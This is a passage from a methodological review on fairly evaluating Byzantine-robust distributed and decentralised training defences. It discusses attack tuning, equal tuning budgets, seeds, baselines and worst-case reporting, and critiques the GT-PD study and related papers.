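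Standard attack settings are not necessarily the most harmful ones for a particular defence. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) test defences at a server with three attackers among 20 machines. They set the ALIE attack's strength parameter, z, to 1, while the usual formula would give about 0.07. Some other value could do more harm than either.

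Ruan and colleagues tune their version of ALIE to the aggregation rule by picking the most harmful of six multiples in every round. For gradient tracking, a search like this can miss the worst attack because it measures harm only one round ahead. The six multiples include both signs, so the chosen direction may flip between rounds. If the pushes on the average tracker alternate between 0.3 and −0.3, the tracking drift never exceeds 0.3, but a constant push of 0.03 produces a drift of 3 after 100 rounds. A search against a tracking method should therefore run the whole training for each candidate strength and keep the one that gives the worst final model.

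### Fix the defence before the attacker moves

Defences have settings too, and results depend on whether researchers choose those settings before or after they know the attack. In an invented example, a clipping method with a radius of 0.5 reaches 88% accuracy under attack A and 70% under attack B, while a radius of 2 gives 72% and 86%. If researchers choose the best radius for each attack, they report 88% and 86%. But an agent has to choose one radius without knowing which attack it will face. Its better choice is then a radius of 2, which has a worst result of 72%. Tuning a defence separately for each attack can never lower its reported worst result, and often raises it.

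Bolatov and colleagues appear to tune this way, since they choose a learning rate for each combination of method and attack. All their methods get the same advantage, so the comparison may still be fair, but the accuracies are probably higher than a network would achieve if it had not been tuned for the attack in advance.

A better order is:

1. Tune every defence on a small set of development attacks, with the same number of trials for each defence.
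2. Freeze the settings.
3. Search for the most harmful version of each attack against each frozen defence.
4. Repeat the chosen attacks with new random seeds, and report only these runs.

The last step is necessary because the results of both searches depend partly on chance, and new seeds remove the resulting bias. The lowest of several noisy accuracies tends to overstate the strength of the attack, and the highest tends to overstate the strength of the defence.

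### Give every defence the same effort and information

Using the same learning rate for every method can favour one of them. In Bolatov and colleagues' tests, their normalised method and a baseline with a shrinking step worked best with initial rates between 0.1 and 1, while a baseline with a constant step needed smaller ones, so any single rate would have put at least one method at a disadvantage. A fair comparison should therefore tune each method's rate separately, with the same search budget for each.

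Ruan and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, shows how tuning budgets can become unequal by accident. They try five initial step sizes for each method and report the best result. For the versions with momentum they also try five momentum values, so those versions get 25 combinations instead of five. If all the combinations were equally good and differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best of 25 would still beat the best of five by 0.8 standard deviations on average. Momentum also gave better results in their handwritten-digit tests, where both versions had six step sizes to choose from, so the extra trials probably do not explain the whole advantage.

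Researchers should also choose settings on validation data and use the test images only for the final measurement. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, choose theirs by validation accuracy. Ruan and colleagues report the best test accuracy over all their configurations, which makes every method look slightly better than it is.

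It is harder to give defences equal information than equal tuning effort. Some defences need the number of attackers or a limit on the Byzantine weight, while GT-PD needs neither but has several settings of its own. One solution is to start from the same assumption for every defence, such as at most two Byzantine neighbours per node, and derive each defence's settings from it. A second run in which the assumption is false would show which defences depend on it most.

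Shestakov and colleagues' experiments show how much extra information can help a defence. Their method, Grad-BANT, runs on a server that holds some trusted data. It weights each machine by how well its message agrees with a gradient computed from those data. With 60% of the machines training on false labels, Grad-BANT reaches 86.2% on CIFAR-10, while none of five competitors that also compress their messages exceeds 33.1%. Those five have no trusted data, and without such data no rule can reliably tell an honest minority from a dishonest majority. The results therefore reflect the trusted data at least as much as the algorithm.

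### Hold the network and the data fixed

A fair comparison tests every defence on the same graph, with the same Byzantine positions, data split and starting point. In a sparse network, moving one attacker can give an agent two Byzantine neighbours instead of one, which may be more than its defence can handle. The data split matters because when an agent becomes Byzantine, its data drop out of the honest average. If that agent held most of the images of one digit, every defence will do badly on that digit.

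A simple way to hold these things fixed is to draw them all from one random seed and run every defence with that seed. Researchers can then repeat this with other seeds and compare the defences within each seed. A difficult placement lowers every defence's score, so it adds less noise to the differences between scores.

The comparison must also fix what the attackers may falsify. Attacking only the trackers would leave decentralised SGD unharmed, while attacking only the models would not test the main weakness of a tracking method. A fair comparison lets attackers falsify everything a method sends. For gradient tracking, the search for attacks must then cover false models, false trackers and both together. This gives attackers more options than they have against decentralised SGD, but the comparison should include the extra channel because it is a real disadvantage of tracking.

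### Count vectors as well as rounds

If 20 agents have four neighbours each, they send 80 vectors per round of decentralised SGD and 160 per round of gradient tracking. GT-PD's dropout does not reduce this number. A limit of 48,000 vectors therefore allows 600 rounds of decentralised SGD or 300 rounds of gradient tracking.

The ranking of two defences can depend on whether communication is measured in uploads or rounds. Shestakov and colleagues count full-gradient uploads, so a message compressed to half its size counts as half an upload. With ten machines, 60% of them using false labels, Grad-BANT needs 120 uploads to reach 60% accuracy, while TS-minimum-grad, which does not compress its messages, needs 160. But Grad-BANT uses five uploads per round and TS-minimum-grad uses ten, so Grad-BANT takes 24 rounds and TS-minimum-grad takes 16. Grad-BANT is therefore better when bandwidth is scarce,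 but its extra rounds put it behind when each round is slow to complete.

Matching the number of vectors sent creates another imbalance, because decentralised SGD then runs more rounds and computes twice as many gradients. It can also take smaller steps, which reduces its bias from unequal data. But more rounds give attackers more opportunities, and with a fixed clipping radius, smaller steps make false models more harmful. Because no single budget is neutral, researchers should plot accuracy against both vectors sent and gradients computed, and retune each method for each budget.

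### Separate tracking from the defence

GT-PD-L differs from a decentralised SGD method with a trimmed mean in at least two ways, since it uses both a different training method and a different defence. If it scores higher, the comparison cannot show which change helped. A two-by-two design separates them by running decentralised SGD and gradient tracking, each with both defences:

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
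|---|---|---|
| Decentralised SGD | A | B |
| Gradient tracking | C | D |

C − A is the effect of tracking under the first defence, and D − B is its effect under the second. If these effects differ, tracking suits one defence better than the other, so a single figure for "the benefit of tracking" would be misleading.

Researchers should fill in the table both with and without an attack, because an attack can reverse which method does better. In the earlier example with a false push on the trackers, a leak of 0.1 did much better than no tracking when nobody attacked, but much worse under attack.

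The leak should also be tested with other defences. It doesn't depend on clipping, so a trimmed mean inside the tracking loop could use it too. Comparing GT-PD-L only with a trimmed mean that has no leak could credit clipping and dropout with an improvement that comes from the leak.

### Report more than one accuracy

An attack-free run gives the baseline for measuring how much accuracy an attack removes. Robust rules introduce error even when every agent is honest, and Ruan and colleagues cite a proof of the minimum error. In the earlier example where b of the n messages are 1 and the rest are 0, a rule that tolerates b attackers must return 0. If every agent is honest, the true mean is b/n, and the squared error is b/(n − b) times the variance of the messages. For a rule that tolerates four attackers among 20 machines, the squared error is a quarter of the variance.

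The attacked and attack-free runs have to use the same data split. When Shestakov and colleagues made their machines' data very unequal, Grad-BANT's accuracy under IPM fell by 15.8 points, from 82.7% to 66.9%. Even without an attack, it fell by 6.8 points, from 91.0% to 84.2%.

Two more baselines help to interpret the scores. Ruan and colleagues include a run that averages only the honest machines, which shows what perfect knowledge of the attackers would achieve. On a network, it also helps to include a run in which every agent trains alone. As Schroth and colleagues explain, making a rule less sensitive to outliers also makes it less efficient, and the least sensitive rule is to ignore all other agents. If agents using a defence do no better than agents training alone, they have lost the benefit of cooperation in exchange for protection from the attackers.

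A fair comparison also requires repeating each run with several seeds. Bolatov and colleagues use three and report how much the results vary. Under a sign-flip attack, one of their baselines averages 76.5% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, and their own method averages 86.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 95% interval for the baseline's mean would extend 29 points either side, so three runs cannot establish that its average is lower. They do show that its results vary much more, which a single run could not have shown. Several other results in the same table have standard deviations of about 4.6 points, and for these even ten seeds would give a 95% interval extending about 3.3 points either side of the mean.

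Average accuracy can hide the failure of a single honest agent. If 15 honest agents reach 90% and the attackers hold the sixteenth at 10%, the average is 85%. A defence that brings all 16 to 84% has a lower average, although it protects every agent. The accuracy of the worst honest agent shows the difference, at 10% in the first case and 84% in the second. Consensus error, read alongside accuracy, helps to show whether the agents have drifted apart.

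A fair comparison should use results from the end of training. Shestakov and colleagues report the best accuracy each method reached at any point in training, which would hide a collapse like GT-PD's under ALIE.

### Average over attacks or worst attack?

Suppose two invented defences get these accuracies, in per cent:

| | Sign-flip | IPM | ALIE | Dissensus | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
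| Defence P | 90 | 90 | 89 | 55 | 81 | 55 |
| Defence Q | 80 | 79 | 78 | 75 | 78 | 75 |

P has the better average, but an attacker that knows the defence will use dissensus, against which Q is 20 points better. The average also depends on how many weak attacks the researchers include. Adding a second version of sign-flip with the same scores as the first would increase P's lead from 3 points to 4.4. The worst result cannot rise when a study adds more attacks. It is also the more appropriate summary for Byzantine agents, which by definition choose their messages to do harm. An average makes sense if the faults come from broken machines instead of an opponent.

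Shestakov and colleagues' results contain a reversal of this kind. Over five attacks, TS-minimum-grad averages 84.2% and a related method, TS-momentum, averages 82.9%. The worst attack for both is IPM, under which TS-minimum-grad reaches 67.7% and TS-momentum reaches 70.0%. But 70% of the machines were Byzantine in the IPM test, compared with 40% to 60% in the others. IPM may therefore be the worst attack partly because it had the most attackers, so a fair search for the worst attack has to keep the number of attackers fixed.

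### How does the GT-PD study measure up?

Dezhboro and colleagues meet some of these requirements. They describe one network and one kind of data split for all methods, start every agent from the same point, check that the honest agents can reach one another, and plot consensus error over time. They also publish how often agents kept their links open. The table compares their image experiments with the two server studies that come closest to parts of the protocol:

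| | Dezhboro and colleagues | Ruan and colleagues | Bolatov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Network | Server | Server |
| Attack strength | Not stated | ALIE tuned to each rule, sign-flip fixed | Fixed |
| Step size | One value | Chosen from a grid | Tuned for each configuration |
| Attack-free run | No | Yes | Not among the main results |
| Repeated seeds | None mentioned | None mentioned | Three |

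The main weakness of the GT-PD study is its choice of competitors. It compares GT-PD only with unprotected gradient tracking and one other defence, the trimmed mean. Dezhboro and colleagues discuss ClippedGossip and the paper that introduced IOS but test neither method. They repeat the objection that agents cannot compute ClippedGossip's thresholds, but they could have tested it with a constant radius or the adaptive rule. ClippedGossip is the method most similar to GT-PD, so without this test it is unclear whether dropout and tracking add anything to clipping.

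The trimmed mean may also have been at a disadvantage on this network. Dezhboro and colleagues do not say how many values each agent discards. Each agent has four neighbours, so if it discards the largest and smallest of their values, it keeps two. This rule is meant to handle at most one Byzantine neighbour, but with randomly placed attackers, about 18% of honest agents would have at least two. Discarding two values at each end would leave an agent with only its own value. Trimming would work better on a network with more neighbours per agent, and the four-point gap might shrink there.

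It is also unclear whether the trimmed mean ran inside gradient tracking or decentralised SGD. If it ran inside decentralised SGD, GT-PD sent twice as much data in the same number of rounds, and the comparison mixes two effects. If it ran inside gradient tracking, the trimmed mean probably had no leak, while GT-PD-L did. There is no run of GT-PD-L without tracking (β = 1). It would be easy to add, although the agents would still have to exchange gradients for the trust score.

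The other large gap is the missing attack strengths. Without them, nobody can repeat the tests exactly or judge how close the attacks came to the most damaging ones possible. GT-PD-L scores highest under ALIE, which is supposed to be the hard test. This suggests that these ALIE messages were poorly suited to attacking a method with a leak, and a search over their size and direction might have found more damaging ones. Without an attack-free run, readers cannot tell whether ALIE lowered GT-PD-L's accuracy at all.

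GT-PD-L leads the trimmed mean by 4.1 points on worst result (86.7% against 82.6%) and by 3.6 points on average, so the 4.3 points that the abstract mentions are not due to one favourable column. However, the attacks were untuned, and each result apparently comes from a single run. A four-point lead would be convincing if results varied by a few tenths of a point between seeds, but not if they varied as much as some of Bolatov and colleagues' did.

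### The case for a simple shared set of attacks

Tuned attacks also have drawbacks. Researchers who design a defence have little reason to search hard for attacks that break it, but good reason to search hard for attacks that break its competitors. A weak search is difficult to detect from the published results. Using a fixed set of attacks with published formulas leaves less room for this bias, lets others repeat the tests, and makes results from different papers easier to compare. It also takes less computation. Suppose a study tests four defences, each with decentralised SGD and with tracking, against five attacks. Tuning with 12 settings against three development attacks takes 288 runs, and the final tests, including attack-free ones, take 480 with ten seeds. Searching seven strengths per attack, with three choices of channel for the tracking methods, adds 560 runs. That many runs is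 practical for a linear classifier on handwritten digits but not for a large neural network.

These are good reasons to publish results on a fixed set of attacks, but those results are not enough on their own. Once designers know the set, they can tune their defences to it, deliberately or not, and a high score is then weak evidence of how a defence will handle a new attack. A study can report results from both the fixed set and a search that starts from it. The fixed results are then repeatable, and the worst attack from the search is at least as harmful as the worst in the set. Publishing the search budget and the attack strengths found would let others check whether the search effort was equal across defences.

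A shared set of attacks also needs shared code, because the same name can refer to different attacks. Bolatov and colleagues' "Mimic" attackers behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the average honest gradient, which is a delayed form of IPM. The usual mimic attacker instead copies an honest agent.

Benchmark suites such as ByzFL and Blades make defences easier to compare by collecting them in common software with the attacks. Both suites are designed for federated learning, where a server combines the updates, so they may not be able to simulate a network without one. A suite for gradient tracking would need to let users choose the graph, the mixing weights and which nodes are Byzantine. It would also need to let an attacker send different messages to different neighbours and falsify models and trackers separately. Without these features, it could not run the dissensus attack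 or the attacks on trackers that make a leak necessary.
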